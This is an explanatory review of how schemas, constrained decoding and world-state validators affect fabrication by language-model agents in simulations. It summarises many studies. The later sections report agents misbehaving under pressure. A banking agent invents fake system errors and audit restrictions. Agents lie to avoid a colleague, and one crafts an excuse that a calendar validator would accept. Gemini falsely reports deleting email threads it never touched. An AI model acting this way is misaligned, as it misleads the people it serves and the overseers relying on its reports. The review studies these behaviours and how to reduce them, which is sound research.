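Most place names take more than one token, and masking them token by token can change which listed place the model chooses. Suppose the closed list contains Oak Diner and River Café. The model's first token is "Oak" with probability 0.8 and "River" with probability 0.2. After "Oak", it continues with "Bistro" (0.9) or "Diner" (0.1). After "River", it always continues with "Café".

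| Name | Model's own probability | Same, restricted to listed names | Masked token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Bistro | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak Diner | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| River Café | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

At the first step, the mask allows both "Oak" and "River" because each begins a listed name, so the model still writes "Oak" 80% of the time. At the second step, the mask blocks "Bistro", so every plan that began with "Oak" ends at Oak Diner. The model now chooses Oak Diner four times as often as River Café, although without the mask it would choose River Café two and a half times as often as Oak Diner.

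The third column shows the distribution that keeps the model's relative probabilities for the valid outputs. It divides each valid output's probability by their total, here 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that moves the output towards this distribution by sampling repeatedly and adjusting the probabilities. The method's outputs were often more likely under the model than those from ordinary masking.

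Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *The Parser Already Knows*. A grammar allows the string 00000 and all 16 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1. If the model considers every digit equally likely, each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all attempts begin with 0 and every digit after that must also be 0.

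They also derive the exact correction. At each step, the software should multiply the probability of each allowed token by the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it continued from that token without a mask. In the restaurant example, this chance is 0.1 after "Oak" and 1 after "River". The products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and dividing each by their sum gives the correct probabilities, 0.29 and 0.71.

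For most grammars, nobody can compute this chance exactly because there are too many possible continuations. Letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs gives exactly the right distribution, but would take about 1 / 0.28 = 3.6 attempts per plan here, and far more where valid outputs are rare. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small model to estimate the chance from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. On logical formulas and database queries, their method came four to five times closer to the target distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long. The repeated-sampling method took up to 20 times as long as masking and, on average, ended up further from the target.

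Simpler solutions work for a short, closed list. With ten locations, the software can compute the model's probability for each complete name and rescale the ten probabilities to sum to one. *JevSpawn* (2026) similarly suggests treating a field with known possible values as a choice among those values. The developer could also number the locations so that each takes one token, although the order and formatting of the options can then influence the choice.

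The distortion never lets an unlisted place through, so it doesn't weaken the guarantees, but it can bias a result. If the marketing town had an Oak Diner, masking would send the customers of an invented "Oak Bistro" there only because the two names begin with the same word, and the diner's market share would rise. The correction removes this bias but restores only the model's own probabilities, which may have no basis in the log.

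### Lists rebuilt from the world state

A fixed list of locations goes out of date when a shop closes or a character opens a new one. A program can avoid this by building a new list before each decision. For a character who wants dinner, the program would read the world state and include in the schema only places that are open, within reach and affordable.

This turns the schema into a simple logic check. Let *s* be the current world state and *C*(*a*, *s*) a condition that is true if the rules permit action *a* in that state. The program sets

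allowed actions = all *a* for which *C*(*a*, *s*) is true.

The list then contains exactly the actions that meet the condition. It applies the condition before the model answers, whereas a validator would apply it afterwards. *GrammarRL* (2026) explains that masking works with any constraint for which software can determine the allowed next tokens from the text so far. The list can therefore come from the world state as easily as from a fixed schema.

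Games offer well-developed examples of closed lists. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes functions that work out a game-playing program's valid moves from the state of the game. In a corridor from the game MiniHack, the function reads the eight surrounding tiles and allows a step only onto floor, stairs, a corridor or an open door. It lets the program open a door only if a closed door is next to the program. Waiting is always valid, so the program always has at least one move. A closed list for a simulated town also needs an option that is always valid, because a mask that blocks every token leaves the model nothing to pick.

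The same technique works for facts about the past. In *Stateful CARS*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) consider agents that may issue a refund only after checking the customer's identity, or use an identifier only after a tool has returned it. In the marketing town, a program could limit the companion list to residents whose agreement to dinner is recorded in the event log. An agent then couldn't list Sophie until she had agreed. This is the strongest version of the case for schemas, since it blocks plausible but unsupported claims as well as places that don't exist.

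It doesn't remove the distortion, which can build up over a series of actions just as it does over a series of tokens. An action may be valid now but leave few valid ways to continue. Shihab and colleagues studied workflows small enough that they could calculate every possible run. Masking with full knowledge of the state produced only valid runs, but their distribution differed from the model's own distribution over valid runs by up to 0.97, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Such a difference would mislead a researcher who wants to know how often characters choose one course over another.

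A changed list also causes a delay the first time it is used, because Anthropic compiles a grammar for each new schema. It stores the grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Ten locations can form at most 1,023 different non-empty lists, and opening hours would probably produce only a few of these, so most requests could use a stored grammar. Lists of people, objects and past agreements vary much more, so they would probably require new grammars more often.

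Conditions that involve several fields are harder to handle. Whether a character can afford dinner depends on the restaurant, the dish and perhaps the hour. With three restaurants, 20 dishes at each and 24 hours, a single list of combinations would have up to 1,440 entries, while OpenAI allows 1,000 across all closed lists in a schema. The program could ask for the restaurant first and then build a list of dishes, but this would take an extra request to the model. If several characters act at once, two of them may choose the last free table from lists that were both correct when the program built them. The program therefore still has to check each action before it changes the world state.

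## The view that facts and rules must be kept outside the model

Some developers think that no restriction on the output alone can stop fabrication, because the truth of a statement depends on the state of the simulation. "Sophie is at the diner" may be true at six o'clock and false at seven. A checker that reads only this sentence gives the same result both times, so one result must be wrong. The same applies to any schema, however detailed. A closed list of allowed values avoids the problem only if a program rebuilds it from the world state, and then preventing fabrication depends mainly on that record and the program.

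On this view, the simulation engine must store the facts, and a validator must check proposed changes to them. The model may propose any change, but only the program can write it to the world state.

A capable model can break rules even when they are in its prompt. In *Authoring for Living Worlds*, Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026) first gave GPT-5 the rules and relied on it to do the checking itself. It had to write scenes for several characters, which a video game engine would then act out. GPT-5 worked through six stages and answered in a structured format, with about 3,800 lines of rules and examples in the prompt for the last stage. If the format was invalid, the program prompted it again, up to three times. GPT-5 completed 45 of 50 stories, but the engine could not run any of them. In 21, a character sat down again without having stood up. In five, a character put down an object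 it had never picked up. Others required a laptop in a living room that had none.

In their second design, a program kept the state, and the model built each scene through more than 30 tools. The program offered only actions that were possible at that point and explained every rejection. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, wrote 25 stories this way, and 20 of them ran. The other five crashed or stalled in the engine but didn't break any rules.

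This experiment is the best measured support for the view, but the location of the rules was not the only difference between the designs. The second model looked up places and actions a page at a time, worked in small steps and received immediate feedback on each mistake. The first could try again only when its output was in an invalid format. The experiment therefore shows that a valid format and a long list of rules were not enough for GPT-5, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the checks.

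Scenes could also obey the rules without matching the request. Each of the 25 stories retold an existing scene, so Cudlenco and colleagues could compare the generated events with the original ones. The match was 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missing and added events, compared with 0.55 for a random scene of the same kind. In one story, the model added a phone interlude and a second scene. The program did not reject these additions because every added action was legal.

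### Preconditions, effects and persistence

Programs that plan actions have long relied on three kinds of rule. A precondition must hold before an action can happen. An effect is a change that the action causes. Persistence means that anything the action doesn't change stays the same.

Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024), in *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents*, write these rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic. Let *s* be the current state, *a* an action, and do(*a*, *s*) the state after the action. A fact *F* then holds in do(*a*, *s*) in either of two cases:

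- *a* brings about *F* in *s*
- *F* already holds in *s*, and *a* does not end it

For the action "character *c* goes to place *p*", the precondition could be:

allowed(go(*c*, *p*), *s*) if *p* exists in *s*, *p* is open in *s*, and *c* can reach *p* in *s*.

The effect is that *c* is at *p* and no longer at the previous place. The character's money, Sophie's location and the menu prices do not change. Suppose it is seven in the evening, the Local Diner closed at six, and roadworks have cut off the Coffee Shop.

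| Proposed place | Exists | Open | Reachable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bistro near Oak View Condos | No | Not checked | Not checked | Rejected |
| Local Diner | Yes | No | Not checked | Rejected |
| Coffee Shop | Yes | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Fried Chicken Shop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

Prolog treats anything it cannot derive from the record as false, so the bistro fails the first condition because it is missing from the record, and nobody has to list the places that don't exist. The program can also return the failed condition to the model, although a blocked agent may respond by inventing an obstacle.

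If a character opens a bistro under the rules, the bistro persists as an effect of that action, so later plans to eat there pass the first condition. *CASSANDRA* (2026) uses a separate function for changes that need no action, such as the clock moving forward or the payment of fixed salaries.

These rules support a simple proof that the record never contains a fabricated fact, no matter how often the model generates one. The record starts with only the facts that the designer put there, and each step adds only the effects of permitted events. This guarantee is much stronger than a schema's, but it assumes that the rules are right, and it covers only what the program records.

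### A game world stored in files

Huang, Li and Fang (2026), in *Orchestrated Reality*, apply the idea to games in which a language model narrates the world for a human player. They blame lost and contradictory facts on the design of existing systems, where the narration can assert any change and no program checks it. In their framework, the world consists of JSON files for its towns, characters, quests and so on. An action is a pair *a* = (*k*, *x*ₖ), where *k* is a kind of action, such as "move" or "give", and *x*ₖ contains its details, such as the destination. Each turn has four steps:

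1. **Plan.** The program collects the part of the world state that matters for the player's action.
2. **Diff.** The model returns a passage of narration and a list of proposed changes to the files.
3. **Validate.** The program accepts a change only if it matches the schema, the character behind it has permission to alter that entry, and the game's rules allow it.
4. **Apply.** The program saves the accepted changes together and adds the event to the log. It also computes a hash, a code that identifies the exact state of the world.

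In one example, the player walks from the town square into a tavern. The model proposes one change, to the player's position. The program saves the change because the tavern is a valid value for the position field, players may change their own position, and entering a public tavern requires no special skill. The narration adds a heavy oak door, the smell of ale, and Milo the barkeep wiping a glass.

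The program never checks the narration, which the model writes in the same reply as the proposed change. Milo's glass is a harmless detail, but if the model had also written that the town guard had fled, the player would have read it as fact while the files still placed the guard in the tavern. Huang and colleagues saw a milder case in a 24-turn session, where a character's missing finger switched between the left and right hand. None of the files recorded which hand it was.

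If the model narrated only after the program had saved the changes, it would at least not describe a change that the program then rejected. The model could still add that the guard fled. Huang and colleagues ran a small comparison with simpler designs, but the scores from their model judge varied too much for them to report an effect. Their work shows how to build such a system, but not how much invention it prevents.

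Other systems also combine strict and loose checks. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a simulator that tries out proposed effects on a copy of the state. If its validator rejects a proposal, the agent receives an observation and the state stays the same. But the simulator logs some violations of the state's constraints without blocking them. In *World State Generator* (2026), a program blocks the submission of an unapproved invoice, and the agent then adds the approval to its plan. The program keeps the record, but in most of the paper's domains a language model reads it and decides whether a condition holds.

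### The dinner that never took place

Suppose a character meets a friend at the Coffee Shop and says, "Sophie and I had dinner at the Local Diner last night." The log contains no such dinner. The program treats the remark as the action "speak to the friend", which requires both characters to be awake and in the same place. It therefore allows the action and correctly records that the friend heard the sentence.

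The world state is still accurate, but the friend now remembers a dinner that never happened, and later prompts will draw on that memory. Genome's message about a failed payment got through in the same way. The proof above covers whether a character said something, but not what the character said.

To check the sentence itself, the program needs claims that it can compare with the log:

1. Split the sentence into separate claims: the speaker ate at the diner last night, and Sophie ate there too.
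2. Translate each claim into a query, such as ate(speaker, local_diner, sunday).
3. Run the queries against the log.
4. If a query fails, block the sentence, ask the model to rewrite it, or let it through and record it as unsupported.

The last option matters in simulations where characters may lie. The log must also record the relevant events. If it records where characters go but not what they eat, it can disprove the dinner only when one of the supposed diners was elsewhere all evening.

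The second step is the hardest, because people can describe the same dinner in many ways. Someone might say "We finally tried the meatloaf" without naming the diner or Sophie. In practice, a language model translates the speech into the record, and it can make mistakes.

### How LELMA checks an argument

Mensfelt and colleagues' system, LELMA, uses this kind of translation to check a model's reasoning about simple games in which two players choose at the same time and their choices determine their payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other nothing.

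LELMA has three components and a feedback loop. The reasoner, a language model, reads the rules, chooses a move and explains why. The translator, a second language model, turns statements in the explanation into logical queries. The solver, a Prolog program that contains the rules of the game, runs the queries.

Suppose the reasoner chooses move B because "it gives me payoff 3 which is higher than 5". The translator writes this as higher(3, 5). The solver finds it false, and the program sends back a correction in words, stating that payoff 3 is lower than payoff 5. The reasoner then tries again, up to five attempts in all. It may also keep its answer, in case the translation was wrong.

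Mensfelt and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro as reasoners, with GPT-4o as the translator for both. Each model played three games 30 times. The researchers named the moves B and R and rearranged the payoffs to make the games harder for the models to recognise. Three people checked the reasoning, and an answer counted as correct only if all three agreed.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
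| Flawed first answers that LELMA flagged | 61 of 70 | 62 of 73 |
| Correct first answers that it flagged by mistake | 5 of 20 | 2 of 17 |
| Accuracy of detection | 84% | 86% |
| Correct reasoning before feedback | 22% | 19% |
| Correct reasoning after feedback | 78% | 37% |

These results are out of date, since both models date from 2024 or earlier. The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because so many first answers were flawed that a program that flagged every answer would have scored 78% for GPT-4o and 81% for Gemini. The first two rows are more informative. LELMA caught about 87% of GPT-4o's flawed answers but also flagged a quarter of its correct ones.

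The gain from feedback depended heavily on which model did the reasoning. Gemini often repeated its mistake or made a new one. It used all five attempts in 24 of 90 cases, and its last answer was still wrong in 83% of these. LELMA returns that answer anyway, so it gives the model feedback but doesn't block wrong answers.

The corrections also changed the models' choices. GPT-4o cooperated in 97% of its Prisoner's Dilemma games before feedback and 23% after it. Mensfelt and colleagues note that the lower rate is closer to the rate among human players. They also warn that some true corrections may push the model towards one move, for example by pointing out which choice has the better worst-case outcome. A researcher who uses such checks in a simulated society should therefore compare both the characters' decisions and their errors with and without the checks.

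### Claims that pass unchecked

LELMA discards any query that is malformed or doesn't match one of its expected forms. If no queries remain, it accepts the reasoning. It therefore treats a claim it can't translate like one it has confirmed. For instance, Gemini sometimes miscalculated expected payoffs, and the solver had no query for checking them.

The program also replaces unknown names in a query with variables, which match anything. This helps when the translator garbles the name of a move, but in a simulated town it could let invented facts through. If a character claimed to have eaten at the new bistro on Sunday, the query ate(speaker, new_bistro, sunday) would become ate(speaker, *X*, sunday). That query succeeds if the speaker ate anywhere on Sunday, so the claim would pass even though the bistro doesn't exist. A town's validator should treat an unknown place name as an error and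 count untranslated claims separately from confirmed ones.

A simpler approach is to search the finished text for suspicious details. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) does this for an agent that assesses whether new power plants or large consumers can connect to an electricity grid. Simulation software calculates the figures, but the model can answer without running it. When DeepSeek-R1 had to state the maximum load at one point in a test grid, it made up a figure of about 127 megawatts, while the software's figure was 3.9.

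Besides instructing the model not to invent figures, Shamseldein added two checks in ordinary code. One detects questions about capacity and runs the calculation, rather than letting the model decide whether to run it. The other scans the finished answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If it finds one and no analysis tool has run during that turn, it adds a warning.

The scan leaves the invented number in place. A single tool call also exempts every number in the answer, and the scan's patterns can miss unusual wording. Shamseldein tested two models on eight capacity questions each, with both code checks on and with both off. The scanner found no invented figures in either condition because the models used the calculation tool every time, so the test could not show whether the checks reduce fabrication. A similar scan in a simulated town would be a form of entity matching.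 With little computation, it could catch restaurants that aren't on the map, but it could not catch the dinner with Sophie.

### Who writes the rules

The methods described so far depend on someone writing correct rules. A simulated town with shops, jobs, friendships and elections may need hundreds of them, so developers increasingly have language models write them before the run. This moves the risk of invention from the characters' actions to the rules used to check them.

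Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AgentSkiller* when they generated practice environments for agents. Each environment has a database, tools and a policy that sets out when the agent may use each tool. The model that wrote the policies often invented rules about fields that were not in the database, such as a check on a customer's "premium_status".

Sun and colleagues now give the model a summary of the database and forbid it to mention anything else. A second language model compares the policy with the database schema and replaces invented fields, but they do not report how many it misses. Even a perfect check of field names would not catch a rule that misuses real fields, such as one that gives refunds only to closed accounts. Their system later turns the policies into code and tests it, but a model also writes the tests, which will pass if they and the code are based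 on the same misunderstanding.

*Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) measures how often model-written rules are right. Its system, GAMA, uses a language model to turn a description of a two-player game into Prolog. If Prolog can't read the code, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five attempts in total. Agents then play the game to test whether the code runs, and a program compares the payoffs with the correct ones.

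The researchers used 110 descriptions of five kinds of game. Half of the descriptions gave numerical payoffs, and the rest described the outcomes only in words, such as "minor sentences" for two prisoners who both stay silent. For these, the model had to choose the numbers, and the program checked only whether they were in the right order for that game. Each model wrote five versions of the rules for every description.

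| Model and description | Valid code | Runs without error | Correct rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with numbers | 100% | 88% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, words only | 100% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, with numbers | 100% | 90% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, words only | 100% | 91% | 68% |

Nearly all the rule sets were valid Prolog, but only about 77% were correct. Accuracy was lowest for Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they don't. When the description contained no numbers, only 34% of Claude's rule sets and 30% of GPT-4o's were correct. Mensfelt and colleagues suspect that some descriptions stated who won without adding that the other player lost.

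Newer models would probably do better on games this small, but a simulated town needs many more rules. If it needed ten rule sets and each had an independent 86% chance of being correct, all ten would be correct only 22% of the time. A wrong rule can also do more harm than a single invented restaurant, because the validator enforces it at every step and records the results as facts. But the rules stay fixed during the run, so people can inspect and test them before it starts, which they can't do with a remark that an agent invents partway through.

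*TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses model-written rules to plan household tasks, such as putting a clean plate on a table. GPT-4.1 writes two Python functions for each type of action, one to check the preconditions and one to apply the effects. It writes all the functions in response to a single request for the whole experiment, and a search program then uses them to find a plan. At the first step of a search, the preconditions cut the average number of possible actions involving relevant objects from 83 to four.

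A model also translates each instruction into conditions that the final state must meet. GPT got these conditions right for 96.0% of tasks, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for 89.1%. In a separate test on 100 tasks, Xu and colleagues compared this method with asking a model after every action whether the task was finished. The translation was correct for 94% of tasks, but the model answered correctly after every action for only 67%. This is a good reason to translate the instruction once and use code for the repeated checks. The 96.0% applies only to the final-state conditions, because Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the generated action rules were correct.

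A more radical solution is to remove the model from the running simulation. *Beyond Black-Box Agents* (Tang and Törnberg, 2026) uses a language model to suggest variables and rules of behaviour, then turn them into code. Researchers can revise or reject its suggestions before the run. Once the simulation starts, ordinary code determines every decision, so the characters cannot invent a restaurant or a conversation.

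Tang and Törnberg tested the approach on Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which residents move if too many of their neighbours belong to the other group. The language model produced a different rule. It combined the share of neighbours from the resident's own group with the share of neighbouring plots that were empty:

signal = α × (share of own group) + (1 − α) × (share of empty plots)

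A resident moves if the signal falls below a threshold. If α is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3, a resident with six empty plots and two neighbours from the other group has a signal of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so it stays. Under Schelling's rule, the same resident would move unless it tolerated having only neighbours from the other group. The generated code also sent residents to a random empty plot, while Schelling's residents go to the nearest satisfactory one.

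The simulation still produced clusters like Schelling's. Tang and Törnberg argue that the new variable makes a hidden assumption visible and leaves the central mechanism intact. But the prompt had mentioned only a preference for similar neighbours, so the language model had in effect invented a preference for empty plots. Anyone who reads the rule can see the addition and delete it before the run. The two case studies do not show how often reviewers would notice such an addition in a less familiar simulation, where they have no original to compare it with.

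## The view that constraints displace or provoke fabrication

Sceptics object that blocking false outputs helps only if a true one is left. They reason from three premises:

1. A constraint divides the possible outputs into allowed and blocked ones.
2. In some situations, the inputs and the event log support none of the allowed outputs.
3. The model has to answer anyway.

In such a situation, the model must either fabricate or break the constraint. Constrained decoding leaves only fabrication.

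Suppose a dinner plan has a required field for the companion who agreed to come. The field accepts only the names of the ten other residents, with no null option, and the character is eating alone. Without a mask, the model writes "nobody" with probability 0.98 and each resident with probability 0.002. The mask blocks "nobody", and rescaling raises each resident's probability to 0.002 / 0.02 = 0.1. The probability of a made-up companion therefore rises from 2% to 100%. The theoretical argument for masking doesn't help here, because the schema doesn't allow the correct answer.

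A blocked action can also lead a model to invent facts. Suppose roadworks have cut off the Coffee Shop, and the validator rejects a character's trip there with only the message "action failed". When the friend who was waiting asks what happened, the character could truthfully say that it doesn't know. But if the prompt requires a concrete reason and forbids any mention of the program, no true answer follows both instructions. The model may then invent a reason, such as a burst pipe, or break one of the instructions.

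The sceptics' second argument is that constraints move fabrications elsewhere. For example, if a closed list keeps the invented bistro out of one field, the model may put it in another. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), researchers at J.P. Morgan, suggest that constrained decoding may have this effect, but they did not test it.

The first argument is logically valid. The dispute is over how often its second premise holds, and what models do when it does.

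### A form with no room for "unknown"

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models the same question and changed only the answer format. The models had to describe how people had reacted to a social-media post, but they saw only the post and its counts of likes and replies, not the text of any reply, so any definite answer was a fabrication. They answered in prose, in a JSON form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or null, and in a form that required a sentiment from a fixed list, several themes and a representative reaction.

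| Model | Prose | Form with an "unknown" option | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models, average | 91% | 94% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 behaved almost exactly as the sceptics would predict. Haiku, however, refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. In a simulation, the program would be unable to read these responses and would have to ask again or skip the character's turn.

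Sonnet and the open-weight models are weaker evidence for the argument. They already fabricated in most of their prose answers, so the form can't have caused much of their fabrication. Also, a model judge scored the prose, while a program scored the forms. This could distort small differences but hardly explains GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100%.

Usman also tried telling the models not to infer sentiment. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction had cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With the required form, it made no difference for four of six models, though each model had only ten trials. A rule such as "do not invent companions" may therefore do little when the companion field is required.

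### Displacement into free text

In a second task in *PhantomFill*, the models had to fill in a form about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment from the closed list in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation from the customer, and wrote "no quote available" in that free-text field. The displacement argument predicts the reverse, that the model would invent facts in the free-text field rather than the closed-list one.

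*Fabrication After Tool Failure* contains a few cases that fit the argument. In one condition, the model had to state, before answering, whether its tool had returned a usable value. Some responses reported the failure correctly and then made up a reason for it. Of the answers marked as failures, the judge classified more than 99.6% as honest, so these cases were rare.

A direct test would compare the number of inventions in the surrounding text with and without a closed list for one field. Neither study did this, so the size of any displacement is unknown.

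### The banking agent that blamed the system

The J.P. Morgan study began with a test of a banking agent running on GPT-4o. A user threatened that the model's connection would "die" unless it handed over billing information. The agent replied three times with what looked like a Python error, then resumed normal service when the user offered a one-time password. Rodríguez and colleagues report that no such error existed in the system, but the transcript alone can't rule out a real failure. The messages have the form that Python software prints when repeated calls to a service fail, and a content filter blocked some of the researchers' later prompts.

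In the controlled experiments, the researchers ran the agent under a finite-state controller, a program that lists the permitted moves from each state. They deleted the move from the start of the conversation to the billing screen, so the agent could never do what the customer wanted, though it still had to help with billing. A second language model, whose instructions did not mention errors or timeouts, played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then used pattern matching and model classifiers to flag the turns in which the agent blamed an invented obstacle, a behavior they call constraint-evasive fabrication.

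They defined nine levels of pressure, from 0 to 8. The higher levels closed off more of the truthful responses.

| Level | What the researchers added | Turns with invented obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Nothing at level 0, then a threat of replacement, permission to give plausible explanations, and hints at evasive strategies | 0 of 360 |
| 4 | A compliance display with a countdown and alerts for violations | 0 of 60 |
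| 5 | Removal of all billing data, and detection of breaks in character | 8 of 60; 14 of 240 in extended sessions |
| 6 | A statement that the agent does not know the bank's policies | 4 of 30 |
| 7 | A ban on retracting earlier claims, example excuses and fragments of error messages | 29 of 60; 71 of 240 in extended sessions |

At level 8, the customer challenged the agent's excuses with contrary evidence. The agent gave up its explicit technical claims but stuck to a single unfounded cover story.

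Some of the inventions were elaborate. At level 5, the prompt described only a customer records screen that was still loading. The agent first blamed an "audit restriction", then a delayed hand-off between the customer record system and a billing module. At level 7, it completed a cut-off error message and added a 30-second timeout. It never repeated the simulated crash from the original test.

Six of the eight extended sessions, each 60 turns long, contained invented obstacles. These obstacles appeared in 8, 1, 5 and 0 turns of the four sessions at level 5, and in 30, 23, 18 and 0 turns of the four at level 7. Rodríguez and colleagues report a 3.8-fold increase between the levels, but they excluded the session with no inventions from the level 5 average and included the one at level 7. Treating these two sessions the same way gives an increase of about fivefold.

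They also tested whether correct information would stop the inventions by adding the customer's balance and next payment to the agent's context partway through. At level 5, the agent used the figures if they were added at turn 5, before it had invented anything. If they were added at turn 10, after one invented obstacle, it acknowledged them but still blamed the system. If they were added at turn 15 or 20, after three or six turns with invented obstacles, it ignored them. At level 7, it ignored them when they were added at turn 10 or 15. The researchers take this as a sign that fabrication reinforces itself.

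### How far to trust the banking study

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Eight extended sessions are too few for a reliable rate. The 60 turns in a session also depend on one another, so the result of 71 in 240 turns rests on closer to four independent observations than 240. The researchers could not release their code or data because of confidentiality.

The sharp threshold between levels 4 and 5 depends on what counts as an invention. The study's text describes invented "audit restrictions" at level 4, although its table counts no inventions there, and elsewhere calls such excuses borderline cases. Under the definition used here, an audit restriction with no basis in the prompt is a fabrication, so the count at level 4 should be above zero. The detector may also have missed some vague policy excuses at lower levels.

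The prompts may have suggested the behaviour. Level 2 permitted plausible explanations, level 3 hinted at evasion and level 7 supplied examples. Hints alone were apparently not enough, since the researchers counted no inventions at level 3. But each level added to the one before, so the inventions at level 5 came from an agent that had already received the hints. Level 5 also both removed the billing data and discouraged breaks in character, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered.

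*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. Four models, including GPT-4o, called business tools that returned empty or unusable data. With a neutral prompt, they gave an invented policy or privacy reason in one of 396 responses. When the prompt told them to protect privacy and restricted information, they did so in 15 of 380. They treated the unusable result as real data far more often, in 56.6% of responses to the neutral prompt. That figure probably overstates fabrication, because it includes replies such as "there is no profile data available", which is a reasonable reading of an empty list.

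The recovery test is the weakest part of the study. The researchers acknowledge that they ran only one trial for each of its six conditions. At level 7, the prompt forbade the agent to retract earlier claims, so the agent may have ignored the balance because it was following the prompt. The agent had also started inventing obstacles before turn 10 in these trials, earlier than in any other session reported at the same levels, and the researchers do not explain why.

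### Newer models under similar pressure

Nobody appears to have repeated the banking experiment on a model from 2026. The closest test is *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), which simulates a company in which agents assign tasks for four employees. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have each said in private messages that they refuse to work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them has to. Their agents must keep the reason private while another agent presses them for "the actual obstacle". An agent can still be truthful by accepting the task with Bob or by declining to explain.

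Seven open-weight models controlled 140 such agents, and 135 of these tried to avoid Bob. Forty-one of the 135 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 misled without a specific falsehood, by presenting a true consideration as if it were the real reason. Only eight of the false claims were outright inventions, such as one agent's claim to have experience from a steering-group preparation that never took place. The headline figure of 107 deceptive agents therefore greatly overstates fabrication in the sense used here.

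Taraz and colleagues also varied the confidentiality rule, which rules out one honest answer. With no such rule, 71% of agents disclosed that they were avoiding Bob, and 21% made false claims. Under the strictest rule, disclosure fell to 1% and false claims rose to 28%. This supports the sceptics, but the effect is modest, because false claims rose by only seven percentage points while disclosure fell by 70. An instruction never to lie barely helped, as 28 of 100 agents made false claims with it, compared with 30 without it.

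Two proprietary models made fewer false claims, Claude Opus 5 in 4 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 20. One Opus agent wrote that it was "not going to manufacture a reason". But in a further experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol found an excuse that a validator would accept. A colleague asked Alice for help at four o'clock, the only time Bob could meet. In 8 of 10 runs, her agent accepted the request and then cited it as a fixed commitment that ruled out working with Bob. In control runs across seven models, where Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, her agent moved or declined the colleague's request in 58 of 62 cases. A calendar check would confirm the appointment but not the claim that it could not be moved.

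A blocked action can also lead to an invented success. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated apps, under various kinds of pressure but always with an honest response available. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of email searches and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Gemini had the highest rate of deceptive reports, while GPT-6 Astra had few and Claude Opus 5 had none in the runs that the judge could decide. The choice of model clearly matters, and having an honest response available did not prevent all fabrication.

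### Honest exits

Defenders of constraints reply that the designer can make the second premise false by giving every field and every decision an honest exit, which is a permitted output meaning "unknown", "no value" or "cannot act". A true answer is then always allowed. In the dinner plan, adding null as a permitted value is enough. For the blocked trip to the Coffee Shop, the validator can return the real reason, so that the character can blame the roadworks.

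The zero count at the low levels of the banking study supports this reply, but the agent avoided inventing obstacles there partly by breaking other rules. Across those 360 turns, Rodríguez and colleagues counted 62 cases in which the agent revealed data from its context and 26 in which it dropped its role, for example by calling itself an AI. In a simulated town, the same behaviour could reveal a character's secret or ruin a scene. The study's compliance officer is a better example. It was the only one of five banking roles that invented nothing at level 5. Its formal manner let it say that it was not authorised to comment, which was true and in character.

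*Fabrication After Tool Failure* provides the best measurements of a deliberate exit. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 688 questions after a tool had returned an unusable result. With a prompt that told it to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.10% of its responses were dishonest, meaning that they stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for refusing. The researchers then compared three changes:

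| Change to the prompt | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Added an instruction to check the result | 6.54% |
| Replaced the original instruction with one to check the result | 4.51% |
| Required a line reading "OK" or "FAILED" before the answer | 0.87% |

The last change also told the model to check the result, but only that change named a state in which the model had no value to give. It worked less well with the prompts of three widely used agent frameworks. Under CrewAI's prompt, for instance, dishonest responses fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so these figures do not measure how often the model would wrongly report a failure when the data was good.

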